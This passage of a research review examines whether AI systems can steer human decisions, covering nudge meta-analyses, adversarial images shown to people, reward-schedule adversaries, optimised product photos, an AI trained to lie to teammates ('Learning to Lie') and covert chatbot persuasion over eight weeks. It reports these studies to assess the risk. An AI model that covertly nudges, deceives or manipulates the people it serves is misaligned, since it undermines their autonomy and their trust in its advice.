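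In ordinary use, the lean comes from the model's training and may carry some information about which option is better, but it is much the same for everyone who uses the model. If 50 teams each follow a good human colleague on a close call, their choices will vary, and the disagreement will show that the answer depends on judgment. Most of those teams would make the same choice if they all followed an agent that picks the same options in 91% of runs. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that such agreement could look like independent confirmation, including in AI safety research. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. After hearing both sides, an analyst could still take the agent's advice, but would at least know there was a choice to make.

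## Whether changing one feature of a choice works in large trials

The agent in the coin-flip trial gave reasons for the option it favored, but a nudge such as a ticked box or a reworded sentence doesn't have to give any. Psychologists and economists were testing such changes decades before chatbots existed, so they have far more data on small interventions than AI researchers do. The best-known early studies found very large effects. Later trials and reanalyses found much smaller effects on average, though individual nudges vary a great deal.

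### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. In the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

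The rewording changed no facts but moved the share choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points (95% interval about 40 to 60), or one changed choice for every two people. As in the coin-flip trial, no group saw a neutral wording, so this is the difference between two wordings that push in opposite directions. The choice was also hypothetical, although Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

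They explain it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels better than saving 200, but not three times as good. The square root is a simple function with this property (the theory doesn't require this particular one):

gains: √200 = 14.1, against ⅓ × √600 = 8.2

losses: −√400 = −20, against ⅔ × −√600 = −16.3

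Describing the outcomes as lives saved sets the reference point at everybody dying, so the outcomes are gains and the certain option has the higher value. Describing them as deaths sets the reference point at nobody dying, so they are losses and the gamble is less bad.

By this account, the effect depends on how much of the choice is reworded. If the savings app described both funds by the money a saver would keep, the steady fund should become more attractive. The sentence "even in a bad year you might keep £750" rewords only the technology fund's bad year, so it might help that fund by making its risk look smaller than the steady fund's.

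### Defaults for organ donation

The usual example of a powerful default comes from a 2003 paper by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. In four European countries where people had to sign up as organ donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. In seven countries that counted everyone as a donor unless they objected, between 86% and almost 100% remained donors. The Netherlands, the highest in the first group, was 58 points below Sweden, the lowest in the second.

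Countries differ in many ways besides their forms, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. Participants imagined that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed.

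Agreement to donate differed by 40 points between the two defaults, and nearly all of that difference came from the default against donating. Compared with a free choice, that default lowered agreement by 37 points, while the default in favour raised it by 3 points, which could easily be chance. Most people were willing to donate when asked, so the default in favour could change few people's answers.

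Johnson and Goldstein suggest three reasons why defaults work. People may read a default as a recommendation. Accepting it takes no effort. It also becomes the reference point, so switching feels like a loss. Effort can't explain much of the online result, because changing the answer took one click. It may explain more of the gap between countries, where people had to fill in forms or make phone calls.

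The effect on actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for differences such as religion and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that a default in favour of donation raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Even with such a default, families can object and hospitals may lack the staff or equipment to transplant an organ. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the later evidence, also treats presumed consent as one factor among many. A ticked box in an investment app faces fewer obstacles, because the purchase follows as soon as the saver presses "continue".

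### How publication bias inflates an average

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled about 450 effects from more than 200 studies with over two million participants. It reported the average as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, so that effects on calories, savings and yes-or-no choices could be compared. The average was originally 0.45 and fell to 0.43 after a correction to the data. If half of people would choose the target option anyway, a d of 0.43 corresponds to an increase of roughly 17 percentage points, or one changed choice for every six people.

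Publication bias makes such averages too high. Researchers are more likely to write up statistically significant results, and journals are more likely to accept them. Suppose many teams test a default on 100 savers per group, and its true effect is 2 points. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 14 points to be significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published effect will be at least that large, and so will their average. With 10,000 savers per group, a difference of 1.4 points is enough, so publication bias inflates the results of large trials much less.

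One sign of this bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern and calculated that correcting for severe bias would reduce the average effect to almost nothing. They considered moderate bias more likely, however, and kept the uncorrected figure as their main result.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines two kinds of correction. One estimates how much less likely studies were to be published if their results were not significant. The other estimates how effects shrink as studies become more precise, and extends that trend to a study with no sampling error. The method gives more weight to the versions of these corrections that predict the data better. The corrected average was d = 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14.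 Under the same assumptions as before, the average means one changed choice for about every 60 people, and the top of the interval means one for about every 18.

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, using only the most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as rewording or comparison with other people | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
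| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

For nudges overall, the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as they fit some effect, so "No evidence" in the paper's title means that the result was undecided, not that the average effect was shown to be zero. For information nudges, the data fit zero 34 times better than they fit some effect. The result for structure nudges was also undecided, and the interval includes a substantial effect. Maier and colleagues did not report a corrected figure for defaults alone.

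Other methods give similar averages. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three corrections to the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They too are less pessimistic about defaults.

### Government trials

A better way to deal with publication bias is to study a set of trials whose results are all available. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to government letters, emails and forms. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials published by academics.

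| | Academic trials | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of people receiving a nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share taking the action without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average risk difference | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| People per changed choice | 11 | 71 |

The smaller effect is still clearly above zero (standard error 0.3 points). DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often spoke to people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

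Some of the academic results were also wrong. In *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) found that the three largest effects all came from one study of bananas in a Swedish supermarket. In one condition, telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands apparently raised the organic bananas' share of banana sales from 25% to 76%. But the study compared those sales with the previous week's, not with those of a randomly assigned group. After dropping the problematic studies, DellaVigna and Linos lowered the academic average to 6.4 percentage points, or about one changed choice for every 16 people.

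The figure of 1.4 points is a good estimate for reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with other people, but it is little use for predicting the effect of pre-ticked boxes or other defaults. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of the main analysis, and the nudge units had hardly tested any, because government agencies can rarely change a default. The figure is also an average across the versions tested, but an agency can go on to use the best one.

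An effect of this size matters for an AI system because it can message many people at almost no extra cost. Among a million savers, 1.4 percentage points is 14,000 changed choices. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 12,000 people per group, so an evaluation with a few hundred participants would most likely miss it.

### What the average hides

Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, argue that the average effect of all nudges has no useful meaning, with or without a correction. In the data that Mertens and colleagues pooled, the largest food effect came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta after it served bigger portions. The smallest came from a hypothetical menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Averaging the two doesn't help a designer predict the effect of a third change, such as whether a ticked box will sell the technology fund.

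They also point to an odd result for financial decisions, where the corrected analysis found an average effect of zero and no evidence that effects vary. Taken literally, this means that neither preselecting an insurance policy nor reminding people of a promise to repay a loan has any effect. That is hard to believe and suggests the correction can go too far.

The effects of defaults vary widely. In a study that Uri and colleagues describe, economists registering for a conference could pay a fee to offset the carbon emissions of their travel. Of those who had to opt in, 39% paid, compared with 44% of those who had to opt out. That is a difference of 5 percentage points, while the difference in the organ donation experiment was 40. Perhaps the economists already had a view on such fees, or noticed the box because it would cost them money. Either could also be true of a saver with £1,000 at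 stake.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects spread evenly on both sides of their average. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so an average near zero requires many unpublished negative results. The data would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones. In Maier and colleagues' model, the positive true effects have an average d of 0.26.

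The point about symmetry is a good one, but the figure of 0.26 doesn't show that nudges work in general. If effects were centred on exactly zero, with the spread this model implies, the positive ones would still average about 0.24. A designer who can't tell in advance which nudges will work can expect only the overall average. Szaszi and colleagues add that publication bias may account for some of the apparent spread.

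Newer reviews have not settled the dispute. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) pooled 89 studies of health messages that tell people how others behave or what others think they should do. The average d was 0.1, and it disappeared after a correction for publication bias. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, describes a synthesis of 14 earlier meta-analyses covering about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27 before correction, and either 0.29 or 0.004 afterward, depending on the correction used. Structure nudges again had a larger average effect than information nudges (0.40 against 0.23), but the difference could have been due to chance.

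Large trials give little support to the idea that any small change at the moment of choice is enough to shift a decision. Reminders and reworded letters usually change what one or two people in a hundred do. Defaults probably do better, sometimes much better, but nobody has a precise corrected estimate of how much.

### Nudges that an AI writes or chooses

Variation gives an AI system something to exploit. A letter from a government agency goes to everybody in the same form, whereas an assistant could choose a different nudge for each person. Suppose one message raises purchases of the technology fund by 6 points among half of savers and lowers them by 4 among the rest, and another message does the reverse. Either message, sent to everyone, has an average effect of 1 point. If the assistant picks the better message for a share q of savers, the effect is

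6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4

Picking at random (q = 0.5) gives 1 point, or 100 people per changed choice. Being right 70% of the time gives 3 points, and being right every time gives 6, or 17 people per changed choice. The gain depends on how well the assistant can predict who responds to what. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal details added less than half a point to the effect of a conversation, so we can't assume the assistant will predict well.

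Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, tested AI-written nudges on real behaviour. For five weeks, 233 students in Beijing dormitories received a weekly report comparing their electricity and hot-water use with that of similar students. One group opened it as text through a link, and another saw it as an image in the chat. A third group got the image plus suggestions that language models wrote for each student from a profile, recent use and earlier replies. The suggestions came with an everyday scenario and an estimate of the savings.

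| Saving compared with the weeks before | Text report | Image report | Image report and AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 14.1% | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Hot water | 4.3% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

The AI suggestions reduced electricity use by 0.49 kilowatt-hours per room per day compared with the image report alone (p = 0.023). The difference in hot water use between those two groups was small and could easily be chance (p = 0.627). The electricity advantage over the text report was 8.4 percentage points after one weekly message and 18.3 after two, then stayed about level. This resembles a dose-response curve that flattens early, but every student in the group received all five messages, so the trial can't show what two messages alone would have done.

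No group received ordinary advice, so the result doesn't show that personalisation worked or that an AI was necessary. A standard list of tips might have saved as much electricity. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a survey experiment on people's intentions to save water and energy, has the same limitation, since only the AI group's messages included tips. A trial could isolate personalisation by sending some students suggestions that the AI had written for somebody else. If those worked equally well, tailoring the suggestions to each student would have had no added effect.

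The electricity effect may also be smaller than measured. Li and colleagues had usable electricity data from only 169 students, so a difference from the text report smaller than about 0.45 kilowatt-hours would not have been significant. The measured difference was 0.56. Published effects tend to be too large when a study has too few participants to detect smaller ones. Mertens and colleagues describe a trial with more than 600,000 American households in which letters comparing people's energy use with their neighbours' reduced consumption by 2%. The AI nudges may be better than those letters, but the same kind of trial with thousands of people would probably find an advantage smaller than 18 points.

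Li and colleagues also cite a less encouraging chatbot trial. Conversations raised people's intentions to act, but the gain had disappeared 45 days later, and no version increased the share who said they had acted. The electricity trial measured actual consumption, although the students themselves copied the figures from the university's records.

An assistant could also adjust its nudges after every choice instead of once a week. In a laboratory game, an algorithm that moved small rewards around in response to each choice drew 69.8% of choices to one of two equally rewarded options, as Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. This took 100 choices per person, so it is evidence that repeated adjustment works, not that a single nudge does.

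Personalised nudges would be harder to audit than ordinary ones. A regulator can open an app, find a ticked box that every saver sees and test it on a large group, but there is no single nudge to test if an assistant gives each saver a different sentence. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that personalisation by a central designer conflicts with transparency and accountability for this kind of influence, and that it can fail the people who most need help even when the average result is good. An auditor could still randomise which savers get the personalised system and compare the funds they buy, but that would require the operator's cooperation and, to detect effects of a point or two, tens of thousands of savers.

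## Whether computed changes can steer human perception and choice

People who design reminders and letters start from a rough idea of what might work. The attacks on image classifiers described earlier instead use a computer search to produce altered images, called adversarial examples. If people had similar weaknesses, an AI system could search for an edit that changes a saver's choice, even if nobody knew why the edit worked.

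A program can't run such a search directly on a person, so researchers run it on a computer model that stands in for the person, then show people the result. Alterations that fool one classifier often fool others with different designs, so some might also fool human vision.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested on 38 people whether computed changes to pictures can steer human choices. They altered each picture to fool all ten of a set of classifiers, and gave each classifier a blurring layer that imitates the eye's poor resolution away from the centre of gaze. They changed each colour value by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by rapidly changing random patterns,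 and viewers then had a little over two seconds to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

An alteration could cause mistakes just by making the picture messier. To check for this, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the same picture. The flipped version has the same texture and contrast but no longer lines up with what the picture shows. It changed the answers of two other classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the original alteration fooled them 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the original than with the flipped version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of people, and reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points between the two versions.

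In another condition, viewers had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, the researchers altered an image of an aeroplane towards "dog", by up to 40 levels, and asked viewers whether it was a cat or a dog. Viewers chose the target label more than half the time.

Typical pictures from the experiment did not fool people who had unlimited time to look at them. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that slower feedback within the brain may correct the first impression. Someone reading an investment app has plenty of time for that correction.

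### Two levels out of 255

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations. People saw two versions of the same picture side by side until they answered. Both might show an omelette, one altered so that classifiers rate it as more like a cat and the other as more like a truck. The researchers sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Answers to the same pair depended on the question, so people weren't simply choosing whichever version looked more distorted.

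The smallest alteration changed no colour value by more than 2 out of 255. With it, people chose the version that the classifiers favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the alteration changed about one answer in 50. A classifier not used to make the alterations chose that version 85.3% of the time. Averaged over alterations of 2 to 16 levels, the effect on people was 5 to 7 percentage points.

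Reliably detecting a 2-percentage-point departure from 50% takes about 4,900 independent answers. The researchers could collect enough because 389 people each judged many pairs. An effect this small is little help in predicting any one person's next answer, but Veerabadran and colleagues point out that an automated system could apply it to very many people.

### Larger effects from robust networks

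Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects by using "robust" networks as the stand-in instead. Developers train these networks on altered pictures until small alterations no longer easily fool them. The alterations that do fool them tend to look more meaningful to people.

The researchers recruited 119 people online, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest alterations in the main tests, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Equally large alterations did not move people towards the target when they were made with an ordinary network or by blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal. The method still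 worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target 55% of the time.

The 2023 papers measure size differently. Veerabadran and colleagues limited the largest change to any one value, while Gaziv and colleagues limited the total distance (the L2 norm) to 30. Each of their pictures consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a distance of 30 would change each number by

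30 / √150,528 = 0.077

or about 20 levels out of 255. That is ten times the smallest alteration in the omelette experiment. It is also nearly a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs, which is about 130. Gaziv and colleagues chose this range because random noise of the same size doesn't stop people recognising a picture.

| Experiment | Viewing time | Size of alteration | Result |
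|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 milliseconds | 32 levels | More errors than with the flipped alteration |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Unlimited | 2 levels | 52% chose the favoured version (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 milliseconds | About 20 levels if spread evenly | 60% chose the target animal (chance 11%) |

### A changed guess or a changed perception

Someone who has to say which of two omelettes is more like a cat has almost nothing to go on, so a very weak influence can change the answer even though the person still sees omelettes. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants a single altered picture and asked what it was, the participants made few mistakes, even with alterations of 16 levels. The 52% therefore measures a bias in a forced guess.

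The animal experiment comes much closer to showing a changed perception. The correct animal was always among the nine options, and most people chose a different one. Results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the short exposure doesn't seem to explain the errors. However, participants choosing among nine buttons couldn't give an answer such as "a dog with odd fur", and nobody in the main experiment could study the picture for as long as they liked.

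An effect this large raises a different doubt, because if most people call an altered photograph of a dog a "bird", it may have become a picture of a bird. Elsayed and colleagues could answer this objection because people with unlimited time still gave the original label. The animal experiment has no such check. Drawing a bird into a photograph within a tight limit on pixel changes is remarkable, but viewers who then report a bird may be describing the screen correctly. In the savings app, this would be more like replacing the photograph than adding an invisible signal.

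Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, are sceptical of comparisons between how people and classifiers respond to adversarial pictures. They found that agreement between the two was weak and varied greatly across pictures and participants. People seemed to be making educated guesses from the available labels and superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Their experiments came before the work with robust networks and compared labels for existing kinds of adversarial picture. The omelette experiment answers part of their objection by asking two questions about each pair, but its participants may still have relied on superficial features.

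Robust networks are also imperfect stand-ins for human perception. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust classifiers gave confident but conflicting answers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. None of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others, with each matching people's answers about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be 50%, because each human answer matched exactly one of the two conflicting labels.

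Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. Their answers matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. An attacker using one of these networks will sometimes find alterations that change the network's answer but not people's. This is consistent with the animal experiment, because an attack needs only some alterations that affect the network and people in the same way.

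### A program that learns to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied the same idea to choices that earned people money, which are more like decisions than recognising an animal is. Participants chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. After each choice they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, a program set whether each square would pay. The program was designed to get people to choose one of the squares, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so neither was better overall.

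The researchers began by building a model of how people make these choices. They took records from 484 people who had done the task with no program trying to steer them. They trained a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one trial to the next, to predict each person's next choice. Training minimised the total of

−log(probability the network gave to the choice the person made)

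over all the people and trials. A choice to which the network had given a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to this total, and one to which it had given 10% adds 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most.

They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, to train a second program, the adversary, against it. On each simulated trial, the adversary received the network's memory, the predicted choice, the trial number and a count of the rewards it had used. It could assign a reward to both squares, neither, or just one, and it scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, so the researchers used a simulation instead of people.

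Finally, 157 new people did the task with the trained adversary. The network updated its memory from each person's real choices, and the adversary used that memory to place the next rewards. People chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% in simulation.

The method works because people only learn whether the square they chose gave a reward. The adversary can use up the rewards of the square it is steering a person away from when they are unlikely to choose it. If it always waits until the chance of that choice is 10%, the person will find an average of 2.5 of the square's 25 rewards. Someone who chose evenly between squares with randomly placed rewards would find an average of 12.5.

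In simulations, the adversary often rewarded the target several times in a row at the start and then less often, saving some rewards for when the simulated person moved away from it. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing. The adversary gave them no reward when they tried the other square, then assigned that square a reward on the next trial, when they had usually gone back to the target.

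The 20-point effect is relative to an assumed even split between the two squares, because the experiment had no group with randomly placed rewards. It means that the average participant chose the target about 70 times in 100, not that 20% of participants were swayed.

### Errors and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks. In one, people pressed the space bar whenever they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only which 10% of the 350 trials showed the rare symbol. It received no information about each person's responses, so it had to rely on how people usually respond. It spread the rare symbols through the session but put more of them towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes.

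The 139 people who faced this schedule averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols came at random. That is 23% more, but only about one extra error per 160 trials. The comparison excluded people who made 32 or more errors, so it applies to people who were paying reasonable attention.

The other task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could pass any amount to a program. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the program then returned all, some or none of it. A program trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut its repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. With 209 people, it earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random.

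The researchers also trained a version to make both sides' earnings equal and tested it on 155 people. If someone invested 10 units, for example, the program would hold 30 and return about a third, leaving each side with 20. This version produced a smaller gap in earnings than random repayments did, so who benefits depends on the goal the program is trained for.

This game used the fewest interventions of the three, only ten repayments. But the experiment didn't test whether the trained program did better than a simple rule, such as the swindler's tactic of paying the first returns promptly.

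### The Choice Engineering Competition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition on the two-option task to test whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants again had 25 rewards to assign to each option over 100 trials. In the static track, they fixed the sequence of rewards in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities. In the dynamic track, they wrote a program that could respond to each person's choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, who earned one cent per reward, and assigned more participants to the entries that were doing well.

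The most effective entry was RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), an adaptive method by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues. The 262 people tested with it chose the target 69.8% of the time. At first the target gives a reward on every second click, then on every third, and later on every fourth and fifth, so that people who stay with it keep finding a new pattern. Choosing the other option breaks the pattern until the person returns to the target. The other option gives its rewards on trials when the target is also due to give one, or at the very end.

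Under this method, people found about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have found by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. About three-quarters of the rewards people found came from the target, so it wrongly appeared to be the better option.

The share choosing the target was well above half early on and kept rising through most of the session. This suggests the effect builds with repeated rewards, although some of it appeared after only a few.

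### Two papers with different winners

Two papers from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about the competition. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that their method beat every other entry, and attribute its success to people's attraction to patterns.

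The most likely explanation is that the two papers cover different tracks, which the organisers judged separately. Technion UK (2025), a press release about the first paper, identifies the model behind the successful schedule as CATIE, a mathematical model of how people choose. That schedule would be the winner among the fixed sequences. *Behind RaCaS*, a post by one of the designers of the adaptive method, says the team also entered a fixed sequence based on intuition. It placed many of the target's rewards early and hid the other option's rewards on trials just after a win, when people rarely switch. It drew about 64% of choices to the target, which was not significantly different from the result of that track's winner.

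The mathematical model produced the best fixed sequence, but its lead was too small to show that models beat intuition. Both versions of RaCaS beat that sequence by somewhere between 2 and 8 points. Some or all of that advantage may come from responding to each person, which a fixed sequence can't do, rather than from the patterns.

The experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues supports this reading. Their adversary came from a quantitative model and had no rule about patterns, yet it reached 70% with the same reward budget, pay and recruitment website. Given the number of participants, either method could really be about three points better than the other. RaCaS also rewarded the target early and hid the other option's rewards, as the trained adversary had learned to do. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether predictability, a feeling of control or ordinary reinforcement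 was responsible. An experiment could separate these by keeping the hidden rewards and delivering the target's rewards at irregular intervals.

### The need for a good model

Steering by computation works much less well when the model of the chooser is wrong. Both research groups tested this in simulations. One simulated chooser used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The other was the network that Dezfouli and colleagues had trained on people's choices.

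| Simulated chooser | Steering method | Target choices when built for this chooser | When built for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Dan and Loewenstein, fixed | 64% | 53% |
| Q-learning | Dan and Loewenstein, adaptive | 70% | 52% |
| Q-learning | Dezfouli and colleagues, adaptive | 73.4% | 55.2% |
| Network trained on people | Dezfouli and colleagues, adaptive | 76.4% | 58.1% |

Most of the effect disappeared when the sequence of rewards was calculated for the wrong chooser. Dan and Loewenstein found that such a sequence drew fewer of the Q-learning program's choices to the target than a crude rule did. The rule, which puts all the target's rewards first and all the other option's last, drew 55%.

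The right model can be of people in general rather than one particular person. The adversary that steered 157 people had learned from 484 others, and it adjusted to each new person during the session. RaCaS reached about 70% with no fitted model, only its designers' hunch about people in general. They had tried out schedules on themselves and their colleagues and noticed that people enjoyed thinking they had worked out the logic.

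### From one-cent choices to a single decision

The competition and the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues limited the number of rewards, but they didn't test whether a few interventions could influence people. Each person faced up to 50 placed rewards over 100 trials. If each reward counts as an intervention, it took five to produce two extra choices of the target. Counting only the rewards people found still gives about 25 interventions per person. By contrast, a ticked box in the savings app is one intervention, and the saver might never see that screen again.

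People had little reason to think hard, because each reward was one cent and a whole session paid about 25 cents in rewards on top of a 40-cent fee. The two options also looked equally good, so people could learn about them only from rewards that the program controlled. A saver choosing between funds can also read about fees, ask a friend or recall earlier losses. Any of these could affect the choice more than a reward schedule, just as the obvious content of a picture affects perception more than a faint alteration.

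The results apply better to decisions that people make many times a day with quick feedback, such as which video to watch or which writing suggestion to accept. An app that runs for months could collect far more data on each user than these researchers had. It would also have hundreds of chances to act on that data, so small interventions could add up to a large influence.

### Optimised photographs, advice and text

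Some newer work uses material closer to everyday decisions. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) searched for edits that make people and AI agents more likely to choose a product, house, job candidate or hotel from its picture. In their own method, an image-editing model makes two versions of a photograph from written instructions. AI judges compare the versions in both orders and explain their preference, and a language model uses their comments to rewrite the losing version's instructions. This repeats until the judges are about evenly split. The edits may change the lighting, framing or background, but must leave the subject of the photograph unchanged.

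The edited pictures made nine AI models more likely to choose the item, and they also significantly shifted people's choices in online experiments with 154 participants. Each picture counts as one intervention and the outcome is a choice, so this is closer to the saver's situation than the animal pictures or the cent rewards. But the edits are plainly visible and resemble ordinary advertising photography, and the search relied on an AI model's judgments instead of a model of human choice. The results show that an AI model's choices can be a usable guide to people's choices, but they don't show that the program found a weakness specific to human vision.

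Elsayed et al. and Veerabadran et al. both suggest that altering a politician's photograph might make the politician seem more or less trustworthy. Their experiments changed only how people classified objects, so they don't show whether this would work.

Other researchers have started to model differences between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures made at the borders between a network's categories. Different people see the same picture as different things. The researchers used a limited amount of data on people's responses to match networks to these individual differences. This could help an attacker choose a picture for a particular viewer, although the categories are again kinds of objects.

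*Learning to Lie* (2025) uses a model of human teammates to decide when an AI should give them false advice. The AI answers honestly for ten rounds, with 75% accuracy, while a program estimates how the people respond. Over the next 15 rounds, the program decides when the AI should lie. To make a lie convincing, the AI backs the answer of the person who has been most accurate so far, when that answer is wrong. The lies hurt the teams' performance. A single lie of this kind looks like an ordinary mistake shared with a good colleague, but the method needs repeated rounds to learn whom to back.

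Very little comparable work exists on text. The closest study, by Li and Yin, altered which facts an explanation highlighted, not a few words of prose. *When AI Persuades* (2026), Fan and colleagues' experiment on convincing explanations for wrong answers, also uses the idea of an adversarial attack, but it measured only trust and didn't search for the smallest edit that would change a decision.

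An AI model could stand in for the reader in such a search, as it did for the photographs. But the Etsy study by Frey and Ethayarajh suggests that text that sways an AI may not sway people.

Large trials of reworded letters found small average effects, but people wrote those letters without a program that searched thousands of versions using a good model of the reader. The trials therefore can't show how far the best one-sentence edit would move a decision. The experiments with pictures and rewards can't show this either, because a sentence changes what the reader understands, and no one has a model of that understanding as accurate as the small network that predicted choices between two squares.

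## Whether people notice small covert pushes, and whether these add up

An assistant that somebody uses every day might influence them through many weak pushes over weeks or months, none of which looks like an attempt to persuade, rather than through one very persuasive message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people.

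### Eight weeks of covert arguments

The researchers built their own chatbot and randomly assigned people to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

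| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question | People per changed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 point | About 100 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 points | About 5 |

One conversation that made no secret of its purpose did ten to twenty times as much as eight weeks of covert arguing.

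The covert effect is small enough to be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and the 95% interval for the covert effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. The interval would be somewhat narrower if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier views. The true effect could be zero or a few percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be near 21 percentage points.

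### Weak pushes or rare ones

People don't talk to a chatbot about economic policy every day. The average effect on a group depends on how many of its members received any covert arguments at all:

average effect = share of people who received them × effect on those people

An average shift of 1 point in people's chance of taking the target position means covert arguing is very weak if everyone received covert arguments. If the topic came up for only one person in 20, the same average means a shift of about 20 points for that person, which would make covert arguing as strong as an open conversation.

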